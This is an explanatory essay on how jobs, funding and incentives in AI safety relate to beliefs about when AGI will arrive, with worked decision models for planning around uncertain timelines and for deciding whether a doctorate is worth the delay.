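# Careers, funding and incentives behind AGI timeline beliefs in AI safety

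## What are AGI timelines, and who in AI safety has something at stake in them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. An AGI timeline is a person's estimate of when such a system will arrive. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, someone who expects AGI in 2029 has reason to choose a different job and donate on a different schedule than someone who expects it in 2060. Jobs and money may in turn affect the estimates, or at least what people are willing to say about them.

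### What the forecasts are about

Researchers have not settled on one definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measures it with test batteries psychologists use on people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems of 2024 and 2025 fail this standard because it demands parity across the whole range of abilities, and they combined wide knowledge with very poor long-term memory storage. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also requires the full range of human cognition. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he has proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity.

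The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a commercial test. The system must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Two people who agree entirely about where the technology is going could therefore give dates years apart because one is predicting when AI will pass an exam and the other when it will meet a labour-market test like this one.

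Many funders speak of transformative AI instead. The term comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a broader term than AGI that would cover a system with large gaps in its abilities as long as its effects were big enough. Readers tended to underestimate how big those effects would have to be, so Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars.

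Strictly speaking, a timeline is a probability distribution over dates, but people usually report only its median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median can hide differences that matter for a decision. Suppose two researchers, Alma and Boris, both have a median of 2036, so both say "ten years" when a colleague asks. Alma thinks progress is steady and fairly predictable, so she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 and a 90% chance by 2041. Boris thinks current methods will either get there soon or stall for a long while, so he gives 40% by 2031 and only 60% by 2050. If both are considering a doctorate that ends in 2031, the chance that AGI arrives before they finish is four times as high on Boris's estimate as on Alma's.

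The average is no better as a summary. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out that if someone gives some chance to AGI never arriving, their average date is undefined unless they leave those cases out.

Published forecasts often leave them out, which changes the number. In October 2026 Hassabis put AGI at 2028 or 2029 (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute had found a median of 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests). Those medians assume that AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. A forecaster with those views would give AGI by 2050 a 40% chance, half of 80%, and would reach 50% only some years later. Assuming AGI comes before 2100, the same experts gave it a 25% chance of arriving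 before 2039, so a median of 2050 doesn't rule out a much earlier date.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the right response to lasting disagreement among experts is a wide range of years. He argues that to hold a narrow range, you would have to think it very unlikely that well-informed people who disagree with you see the matter more clearly than you do.

### Who stands to gain or lose

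Staff at AI safety nonprofits depend most directly on what donors believe. Groups such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research work outside the AI companies. US federal agencies fund little AI safety research, so most of the money comes from donors who worry about transformative AI. Many of those donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes this arrangement, which includes Transformer itself, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety research.

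When such donors think AGI is near, nonprofits grow. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives shorter expert timelines as the first reason for bigger and faster grants, and Redwood is among the organisations it is paying to expand. If donors came to think AGI was forty years off, some of that money might go to global health or farm animal welfare, which Coefficient Giving also funds. People whose whole careers consist of warning about AGI might then struggle to find other work, though a machine-learning engineer would find it easily enough. But a near date also has drawbacks for staff, because it leaves less time to finish the research and is frightening to believe for anyone who also thinks the risk is high.

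Academics have more to lose from a near date, because the benefits of doctorates, tenure and peer review take many years to arrive. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might see writing papers as "standing around". Students who think this way leave for companies or nonprofits. Pay is another reason to leave, since the average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Slow training and careful review seem more worthwhile if AGI is decades away. But academics also benefit from nearer dates, because safety research has become fashionable in computer science departments as transformative AI has come to seem less fanciful, and professors in the area have no shortage of students.

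Safety teams inside frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also have a stake in timelines. Many of their members own shares or promises of shares, which belief in near-term AGI tends to make more valuable. A near date also strengthens their reason for being there, because if the decisive systems are two years away, it matters a lot to be close to the people building them. In exchange, they give up some freedom. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers, mostly worrying about how the work would look, and that this affected which projects people took on. Such limits are easier to accept for two years than for twenty, so a distant date weakens the case for staying. But believing that AGI is both near and dangerous raises the awkward question of whether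 the safety team is helping its employer race to build it.

For grantmakers, the employees who decide where a funder's money goes, a near AGI date brings larger budgets and more colleagues. It may also vindicate them. The head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving writes that those who took short timelines seriously look "increasingly correct". The organisation now has a team to plan for transformative AI within the next few years, which would lose much of its purpose if the date moved later. The organisation as a whole is less exposed, because its other AI teams hedge across different dates and, according to the same post, most of the work is worth doing even under long timelines. Grantmakers can also be blamed for having money left over when AGI arrives, or for spending it on hurried projects when there was time to do better.

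Donors are the only group here that gives money rather than receiving it. Most have no salary that depends on AGI timelines, though they may want to believe that their past gifts were wise. Donors who expect AGI soon have reason to give sooner, while those who expect it later can keep their money invested or support something else in the meantime. For donors whose wealth consists of shares in an AI company, expectations of AGI also help determine how much they have to give.

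People move between these groups. Transformer reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has a founder and several researchers who came from frontier companies, and that it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other funders. A METR employee may have former colleagues at a company and a possible next employer at a foundation, so it is hard to say which AGI timeline would suit that employee best.

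### How interests could reach a stated forecast

Beliefs about timelines shape some career and funding decisions. Hilton's impatient researcher skips the paper because they expect AGI soon, and a funder speeds up its grants for the same reason. Neither has to be biased to do this. A job or grant could also change what someone believes about timelines, or what they say they believe. In both cases, people whose jobs make most sense if AGI is near tend to say that it is near. A survey of the profession's current opinions therefore can't show which influence is at work, but evidence of what people thought before they took the job would help.

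Interests can shape stated beliefs in three ways. The simplest is selection, which can shift a group's opinion without anyone in it changing their mind. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to go into work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compared public predictions and found that the median person working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. The data are old and thin, with 13 statements from AGI researchers since 2000 and 16 from other AI researchers, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the AGI researchers might have known more. Selection can also distort the comparison group, because professional forecasters who become convinced that AGI is close may quit to work on safety, leaving behind forecasters who expect it later on average.

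In motivated reasoning, people judge evidence more favorably when it supports a conclusion they have reason to want. *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda's review of the psychology, found considerable evidence that this happens, but also that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. The room for such justifications varies by subject, and there is a lot of it in AI forecasting.

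A model published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gives an idea of how much. It concerns coding uplift, the factor *u* by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version assumes that *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, and takes *u* = 20 as the point where the leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. The wait in months is then

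*d* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts *u* at 2 today and *d* at 5 months, which gives a wait of about 21 months. An internal survey at Anthropic put *u* at 4, and the project's corrected reading of the Anthropic surveys gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months; with those inputs the wait is about 9 months. If *u* is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest defensible value, and *d* stays at 5 months, the wait is more than 44 months. Someone who wanted an early or a late answer could get either without using an input that looked absurd. The forecasters admit that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" in choosing inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, except that Eli Lifland saw the simplified model's output before he set his own inputs. The obvious motive here is attachment to views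 they had already published, rather than money, but a salary could bias the same choices.

The remaining route changes what people say about timelines but not what they believe. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. This is a mild case, because he chose his tone for its effect but nothing suggests that he privately expects AGI later than he says. A clearer case would be a grant applicant who expects AGI in 2045 but writes 2030 on the form because the funder seems to prefer it.

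### Why a motive does not refute a claim

It is a fallacy to conclude that a claim is probably false because the person making it profits if people believe it. Logic textbooks call this the circumstantial *ad hominem*, which Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* explains as criticizing a speaker's circumstances instead of the argument. C. S. Lewis called a version of it "Bulverism". In a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2023), he objects that you must show that a man is wrong before you explain why he is wrong, and that the only way to check a sum is to work through it yourself.

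Suppose you start with a 30% credence that AGI will arrive within five years, and an expert tells you that it will. If she has no stake in the question, she might say so 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, so hearing her should raise your credence to about 63%. If her job depends on the claim, she might make it 95% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false, and your credence should rise only to about 31%. Her motive removes nearly all the value of her testimony as evidence. Her testimony should push you below 30% only if she is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true, and an ordinary financial interest gives no reason to expect that.

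The origin of a belief does matter when you are relying on the believer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first AI safety organisations, makes this point in *The Genetic Fallacy* with the example of a chess computer, whose moves we trust because we know what kind of process produced them, even though we can't check them ourselves. Klement, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, adds that if someone argues a belief is likely to be true because its truth best explains why people hold it, then offering another explanation is a fair reply. For example, someone might argue that so many people inside the companies expect AGI soon that they must know something, and pointing to those people's shares is a reasonable answer. But it doesn't answer someone who presents a trend in coding uplift and the reasons for extending it. That person may have picked the inputs badly, but you have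 to examine the inputs to find out.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has some motive, often for both earlier and later dates, so counting motives would not settle when AGI will arrive. Discounting forecasts from interested parties has not worked well lately either. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that company leaders, who have perhaps the largest stake of all, had been only slightly too optimistic, while most others had underestimated progress. He scored forecasts of things like benchmarks, revenue and use at work, so the leaders' dates for AGI itself have yet to be tested.

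## Should people plan for an earlier date than they expect?

Someone who thinks AGI is probably twenty years away may still have good reason to spend the next few years preparing for it to arrive in five. Their work might do much more good if AGI comes soon, and a sensible plan depends on both how likely each timeline is and how much the work could achieve on it. In AI safety, "leverage" means how much a unit of work or money changes the outcome if a given timeline turns out to be true.

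### Probability times leverage

Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in five years and a 70% chance of arriving in twenty. She can choose an early project, which helps only if AGI arrives in five years, or a late project, which helps only if it arrives in twenty. She thinks she would be three times as effective in the five-year case. If her impact in the twenty-year case counts as 1, the early project has an expected value of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and the late project 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. She should choose the early project, even though she thinks it has a 70% chance of being useless. If she were only twice as effective in the five-year case, the early project's expected value would be 0.6 and she should choose the late one. The two projects have equal expected value when she is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, times as effective in the five-year case.

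A whole community shouldn't copy her, because the hundredth person on a problem usually adds less than the first. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, expects the chance of solving it to rise roughly with the logarithm of the effort, so that each doubling of effort adds the same amount. A community that puts a share *x* of its effort into the five-year case should then choose *x* to maximise

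0.9 × ln(*x*) + 0.7 × ln(1 − *x*).

The maximum is where 0.9 / *x* = 0.7 / (1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.9 / 1.6. So the best split is 56% of the effort on the five-year case and 44% on the twenty-year case.

This treats the factor of three as fixed, as it would be if the five-year case were simply easier to influence. But the factor might come from neglect, with three people preparing for AGI in twenty years for every one preparing for it in five. In that case the advantage shrinks as people switch to the five-year case, and they should stop once it falls to 2.33. By then the division of effort has gone from 25:75 to 30:70, which matches the probabilities. The factor of three can therefore justify a large shift or a very small one, depending on its source.

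People can also prepare for a late AGI later, but both splits assume that the community divides its effort only once. If AGI hasn't arrived after five years, everyone still has fifteen years to prepare for the twenty-year case. If the community stays the same size and late preparation works as well as early preparation, everyone should spend the first five years on the five-year case, even if it offers no extra leverage. At the end of that period, one more year of the community's work would add 0.3 / 5 = 0.06 to the five-year case and only 0.7 / 15 ≈ 0.047 to the twenty-year case. This result favors the early date far more strongly than the 56:44 split does, but it fails if preparing for the later date has to start now.

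### Why leverage might be higher if AGI comes soon

Cotton-Barratt modelled the choice at a time when, as he put it, almost everyone thought AI much more likely to come late. He compared AI arriving within twenty years (S, for soon) with AI arriving in the five decades after that (L, for later). The value of an extra unit of work on the early case, relative to the late one, was

(*p*S / *p*L) × (*n*S / *n*L) × (*r*L / *r*S),

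where *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work people will have done on it by the time they need a solution. His colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together these give 3.3. So an extra unit of work on early AI was worth about three times as much, on the estimates of people who thought early AI less than a quarter as likely. They disagreed a great deal, though. The lowest estimates of each ratio multiply to 0.12 and the highest to 153.

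Most of that 3.3 comes from neglect, and a large factor for neglect is plausible. If AGI arrives in twenty years rather than five, other people will do four times as much work on the problem before then, even if the field never grows. If the field grows by 10% a year, they will do about nine times as much, and at 25% about forty times as much, not counting work already done. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community between those two rates.

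However, some of that later work may happen because of what people do today. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that anyone who raises the total work on a problem by 1% also raises the total at every later date by 1%. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. At his colleagues' median estimates, work on late AI was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. Real work will fall somewhere between the two models. A technical fix for a current language model may bring nobody new into the field, while a good university course could bring in dozens.

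The world is also easier to predict if AGI comes soon, because we can guess which companies will build it, roughly what methods they will use and who will be in government. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gave the classic account of the difficulty of predicting further ahead, which he called "nearsightedness". He thought that specific research done decades early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, because it might address the wrong risk, someone else might have done it anyway, or later tools might have made it easy. Surveyed experts at the time put the median date for human-level AI at 2040 or 2050, so he recommended building up the movement first and leaving most of the technical work for later. If AGI may be five years away, the same argument favours technical work now.

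In *Broad Timelines*, an essay arguing for a wide range of dates, Ord notes that transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before he wrote it. Anyone who planned in detail for 2026 at the start of 2017 was planning for a different kind of system. Still, knowing who will build AGI helps only people who can influence its builders.

Many people in AI safety now have some influence of this sort because they work at or collaborate with the leading companies. Forethought expects this influence to decline on longer timelines, as governments take more control of AI projects and Chinese developers become more likely to lead. But people who think the current US administration is unusually unlikely to listen to them may have more influence under a later one.

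Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that short timelines are also riskier, and that extra effort usually makes more difference in riskier situations. This is true only up to a point. On a simple model, the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort increases, and the value of a little extra effort is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of catastrophe. That effort is 2.8 times as valuable at a 50% risk as at a 10% risk. At a 95% risk, it is only about half as valuable as at 10%, because the situation is close to hopeless.

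Two people who agree that short timelines are more dangerous could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which timelines to plan for. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely overall should pay close attention to short timelines, where most of the danger probably lies. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely might do better to assume that AGI comes late, since that may be the only case in which humanity has a good chance of avoiding it.

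### Reasons to prepare for a later date

The most obvious objection is that there may be too little time for the work to matter. If one company builds AGI next year and expects a reckless rival to follow within weeks, hardly anyone outside senior positions in companies and governments will have much influence. Leverage therefore varies a lot between people. A security engineer who already works at a frontier company may be several times as effective if AGI comes in three years rather than fifteen, whereas a first-year student may be ten times as effective if it comes in fifteen. The two can be right to make different plans even if they share the same timeline.

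The community as a whole may also have more money, more trained people and a better understanding of the problem later. Forethought adds that if AI becomes able to do its own research at a later date, progress from then on may be slower, which would give people longer to use AI systems as safety researchers. More resources would increase what the community can do in total but make one more researcher less important, so they favour targeting long timelines mainly for people who can help those resources grow.

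The more serious difficulty with focusing on short timelines is that some useful work takes years and can't start late. Ord's 2014 essay gives the most optimistic figure, that an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of labour later. Other work has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year won't achieve what ten people can in ten years. If much of the preparation for late AGI is like this, the community can't spend five years preparing for early AGI before starting on it.

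Of everything on his list, Ord was least sure about work that has to happen in sequence, and he noted that examples from business suggest starting only a couple of years ahead. Movement building looks like a stronger case for starting early because its gains compound. That is a reason for some people to do it now, but not a reason to start research now that could just as well begin in 2031.

In Forethought's essay, Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill also consider how much success would be worth. They point out that preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future would otherwise go well. The value of work against takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the expected value of a future without a takeover, and that expected value might depend on when AI arrives. They compared three dates by which AI might be able to do all AI research and development: the end of 2027,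 2035 and 2045. For each date, they estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, and of society ending up with good values and reflecting on them well, then multiplied these chances together.

| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill differ by a factor of three to five on how good the future will be, but both think it goes best with the middle date. An early date makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power, and a late one makes it more likely that China's government controls much of the future. A future without takeover is worth 29% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027 by Taylor's estimates, and 54% more by MacAskill's.

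This adjustment can change a decision. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 30% chance and 2035 a 70% chance, and thinks they could reduce the risk of takeover three times as much if the date is 2027. Taylor's estimate lowers that advantage from 3 to 2.33, which is the break-even point. MacAskill's lowers it to about 1.95, which favours planning for 2035. If the later date is 2045 instead, the adjustment favours the early date on Taylor's numbers and makes almost no difference on MacAskill's.

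The paper acknowledges that making the estimates on a different day could easily have put the short timeline on top, so it would be unwise to rely on the second decimal place.

Taylor and MacAskill think that counting the value of the future matters more than the figures they give for it. They tentatively advise experienced people who can start on takeover risk at once to focus on the shorter timelines, and funders to focus on dates nearer 2035. They suggest that people trying to improve a future without takeover, for example by preventing coups, look more than ten years ahead. That work only helps if humanity avoids a takeover, which they think is more likely if AI comes late.

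### "Broad Timelines" and a reply

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In *Broad Timelines* he accepts that people should hedge against an early date, and he thinks governments and academics do far too little of this. He worries that the AI safety community may have gone past hedging and started betting on an early date, though he says he isn't sure.

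He asks readers to consider how different the world could be by 2035. Other companies may lead, China may have its own advanced chip industry or have invaded Taiwan, and mass unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. People who take that possibility seriously should be more open to policies that look hopeless today. They should also be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever runs the companies and governments now, and more careful about claims that will discredit them if AGI takes a long time.

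Ord also defends slow projects. He once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its value. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

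The 80% figure is right, but it leaves out leverage, which Ord discusses separately. Compare the book with a quick project that is useful on any timeline and does three times as much good if AI comes within five years. The quick project is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the book has to be 1.4 / 0.8 = 1.75 times as good as the quick project when it arrives in time. Without the extra leverage, it would need to be only 1.25 times as good. Some books would meet the 1.75 threshold, since, as Ord says, a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

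Greenblatt replied under the essay that he agreed with much of it but that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave two reasons besides higher leverage. He thinks short timelines are fairly likely, with about a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thinks work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AGI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AGI comes early. For instance, research on monitoring today's models also trains people who can study later ones.

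Another commenter doubted that short-timeline work does so little harm if AGI takes longer. The commenter argued that AI companies justify advancing the technology by saying that AGI is coming soon anyway and that careful people should be the ones to build it. If AGI would otherwise have taken decades, acting on that reasoning takes away time that everyone else needed. The objection seems right about building more powerful models, but it applies much less to safety research that doesn't speed them up.

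Greenblatt and Ord disagree less than their exchange suggests. Greenblatt concedes that long timelines might deserve more attention if much of the work should go into improving the future rather than preventing catastrophe, and Ord wants a mix of work for short and long timelines. They mostly disagree about how much current work already assumes an early date, and neither offers a count. Another commenter thought the community was hedging badly against early AI, because research on problems other than alignment almost never explains how anyone would solve them in time.

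### Picking one scenario or splitting the effort

An individual can't split a career between timelines as easily as a community can split its staff. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* proposes that researchers estimate the probability of AGI in each of 2027, 2032 and 2042, and decide what they would do if they were certain of each date. They would then estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe, multiply that by the probability of its date, and follow the plan with the highest score. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that maximizes a quantity.) The proposal was a response to newcomers who became convinced of short timelines and abandoned their other plans for urgent projects they weren't yet skilled enough to help with.

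Taken literally, the procedure can choose the wrong plan because it scores each plan only on the date that plan is designed for. For the researcher discussed earlier, AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in five years and a 70% chance of arriving in twenty. Starting work now would achieve 3 in the five-year case, while training first would achieve 2 in the twenty-year case and nothing in the five-year case. The procedure scores these plans at 0.9 and 1.4, so it favors training. But if starting now would also achieve 1 in the twenty-year case, its full value is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6, which is more than 1.4, and she should start now. The "~" in the title, meaning "roughly", leaves room for blending plans, and the proposal does recommend this to people who want some impact on every timeline.

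Commenters raised other problems. One, who expected AGI within five years, thought the choice of dates would mislead people and suggested 2024, 2026 and 2028 instead. Another pointed out that someone who plans as if certain of a date sees no value in learning more about timelines or their own abilities, even though either could change the plan. Coordination is also a problem, because if everyone makes the same calculation and leaves to do a doctorate, the field produces little research in the meantime.

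In a debate about whether six years of extra training is worth the delay, one participant instead suggested that if someone gives equal odds to timelines under ten years, medium timelines and long ones, people might divide themselves roughly 70%, 15% and 15% among them. If returns are logarithmic, this split implies that work has about 4.7 times as much leverage on the short timeline as on either of the others. The participant also thought that, other things being equal, a year of work now could be worth three to ten times a year of work a decade later, because the field is growing so fast.

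The reply was that other things aren't equal, because people working shortly before AGI will know much better what it looks like, and experienced researchers may become more useful as more juniors who need direction join the field. The participant accepted the first point and had offered the split only as an illustration. The split does have an advantage over everyone picking a scenario alone, because somebody still prepares for the less urgent cases.

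### The date believed and the date planned for

The blog Multiplier gives an example of how far the date to plan for can be from the date people expect. It starts from Greenblatt's rough view of when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, with 15% of their importance falling before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% after that. The author then triples the weight on the years before 2029, to reflect higher leverage, and divides the weight on the years after 2036 by three. After rescaling to 100%, the years before 2029 account for about 44%. With these weights, a two-year master's degree starting in 2027 no longer looks worthwhile, though it did before the adjustment. The author acknowledges that the multipliers are unreliable because they come from an internal survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question.

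Someone may organise their life around the next two years while thinking that most of what matters will happen later. Greenblatt wants most people to focus on short timelines, but in April he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, roughly double his earlier estimate (*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 2026).

In the two-date example, a person who is *k* times as effective in the early case (a leverage of *k*) should plan for it whenever its probability is above 1 / (1 + *k*). With a leverage of 3, the threshold is 25%. At the median estimates Cotton-Barratt collected, relevance and neglect together gave a leverage of 15, which puts the threshold at about 6%. For a student who would be only a third as effective in the early case, it is 75%. So an engineer who leaves a secure job for an urgent safety project may not think AGI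 is probably near, and a student who starts a long degree may not think it is far off. To infer their timelines from these choices, you would need to know what each of them believes about their own leverage, so it is simpler to ask them for their probabilities.

Planning for a date can still affect belief in it. One commenter on the argmax proposal expected that working as if AGI were far off while thinking it was probably near would cause a lot of cognitive dissonance. People can relieve this by changing the plan or by coming to believe that the date they are planning for is the likely one. The proposal includes a warning not to adjust probabilities to suit a preferred plan.

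## How do timelines change the choice of training, employer and research topic?

AGI timelines should affect the decision to do a doctorate more clearly than any other career choice, because a doctorate takes four to six years and most of its benefits come afterwards. The size of that effect depends on how much good the training does and on what the student would otherwise have done.

### When a doctorate is worth the wait

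Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year, and safety work counts only if someone does it before then. If the median is *T* years away, the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*T*), which is a half after *T* years and a quarter after 2*T*. A student on a course of *D* years therefore has a 2^(−*D*/*T*) chance of finishing in time. If they do, they can expect as many working years before AGI as they could when they enrolled, because the yearly chance hasn't changed. So if they do nothing useful during the course, it pays only if it multiplies their later output by more than

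2^(*D*/*T*).

Most doctoral students do some useful research, which lowers the bar. If a student produces a share *a* of what they would have produced in a job, the course has to multiply their later output by more than

1 + (1 − *a*) × (2^(*D*/*T*) − 1).

For a five-year doctorate, the break-even multipliers are:

| Median time to AGI | No useful work during the course | Half the usual output |
|---|---|---|
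| 2 years | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 years | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| 20 years | 1.19 | 1.09 |

Getting into a PhD program can take time too. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers, warns in its guide *AI safety technical research* that applicants in machine learning may first need a year or two as a research assistant. If those years are also unproductive and the median estimate for AGI is five years away, seven years of preparation has to multiply later output by 2.6 to break even.

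The model should compare the graduate with the same person after five years of work experience, who would also have improved. It also assumes that a year of work is worth the same whenever someone does it, and that students never quit.

The assumption of a constant yearly chance matters because two people with the same median can need different gains from a doctorate. Alma and Boris, the two imaginary researchers from earlier, both have a median of 2036, but Alma gives AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, while Boris gives it 40% and thinks it may well take until after 2050. If we join their probabilities with straight lines and count thirty years of work, an unproductive doctorate ending in 2031 has to multiply Alma's output by about 1.8 to be worthwhile, and Boris's by only about 1.4. Alma will probably graduate before AGI arrives, but the course takes up half of the roughly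 ten working years she expects to have. Boris is more likely to graduate too late, but if he graduates in time, he probably has a long career ahead.

The order reverses if nearly all of a person's influence comes in the last year before AGI. Then only the chance of graduating in time matters, and the multipliers are 1.1 for Alma and 1.7 for Boris. So they need a view on when their work would matter before they can use their timelines to decide about a doctorate.

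### Does personal fit matter more?

Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, made a similar calculation when he was an adviser at 80,000 Hours. Forecasters on the website Metaculus then gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive more than six years later, and a 9% chance that it already had. If we leave out the 9%, a six-year delay would keep 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value, so it would have to make the person a bit more than twice as effective to break even. The median in that forecast was July 2027, which is about the end of the fourth year for a student who enrolled in autumn 2023.

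Lawsen didn't want readers to rely on the calculation, because he thought such forecasts were unreliable. He expected them to learn more by asking how well a particular doctorate suited them, which depends on factors such as the supervisor, the research group and whether the job they want requires the degree. 80,000 Hours agrees that the benefit of choosing a path that fits probably outweighs the loss from the delay.

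The break-even multiplier shows when this is right. If a doctorate would multiply someone's output by five, they should do one unless their median is below about two years, but if it would multiply their output by 1.1, they shouldn't do one even with a median of twenty. If the median falls from twenty years to five, only people with a multiplier between 1.19 and 2.0 should change their minds. That could be a small group if fit varies as much as 80,000 Hours thinks. But with a median of two years the multiplier has to be 5.7, which few courses could offer, so the claim that timelines don't matter much weakens quickly as the median falls below about five years.

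A commenter objected that shorter timelines should still reduce the number of people doing doctorates, because people would need to be a better fit for one. Lawsen replied that it usually isn't sensible to allocate people by first deciding what share of a community should do what. But the objection doesn't depend on anyone deciding those shares, because the higher requirement applies to each applicant individually and fewer of them will meet it.

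Nobody seems to have measured the multiplier. 80,000 Hours points out that the vast majority of research leads have a doctorate, and says a doctorate mainly helps people practise setting and carrying out their own research agenda. But people who can get into a good programme might have become research leads anyway. The heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, which study how models work internally, have no graduate degrees.

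Much of the case against doctorates gives reason to expect a low multiplier whenever AGI arrives. Students often work alone, see their supervisor once a week and wait months to find out whether an idea was any good. They need publications, so they have reason to choose problems that reviewers will like over problems that developers have. Many become unhappy, which also harms their work.

But someone who forgoes a doctorate may not get a safety job instead. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Someone who can't get a place there or at a company gives up much less by enrolling at a university. They may also add a safety researcher to the field by taking a doctoral place that would otherwise go to someone with no interest in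 safety. If they had taken a job at a safety organisation, they would probably have displaced another safety researcher.

A student can also leave if AGI starts to look closer, and leaving a doctorate is easier than getting into one. But people who have quit doctorates report that it is emotionally hard, and that it helps to decide before starting when to reconsider. The option to leave is also useless if there is no convincing sign of AGI before it arrives.

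### How much does a year of delay cost?

The break-even formula only counts the risk that AGI arrives before the training has made up for the time it took. Some people in AI safety think that even if AGI arrives later than that, work is worth more the earlier it is done. The earlier suggestion that a year of work now could be worth three to ten times a year of work a decade later came from a commenter under Lawsen's essay, who estimated that the value falls by 10–20% a year. Over ten years, a yearly loss of 10% compounds to a factor of 2.9, and a loss of 20% to a factor of 9.3.

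This would greatly change the calculation for a doctorate. With a ten-year median, an unproductive five-year course must multiply later output by 1.41 to be worthwhile. A 10% yearly loss raises that to 2.4, and a 20% loss to 4.3. On its own, a 10% loss weakens the case for training as much as a median of 6.6 years, and a 20% loss as much as a median of 3.1 years. Anyone who accepts the estimate therefore has a strong reason to skip the doctorate, even if they expect AGI to take decades.

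The support for it is thin. The commenter thought the AI safety community was growing by more than 40% a year and would probably still be growing by 10–20% when AGI arrived, if that happened soon. From this they inferred that a year of community building becomes 10–20% more valuable if someone does it a year earlier. That makes sense for recruitment, because recruits go on to recruit others. (Growth at those rates compounds to a factor of 2.6 to 6.2 over ten years, slightly less than the figures above.)

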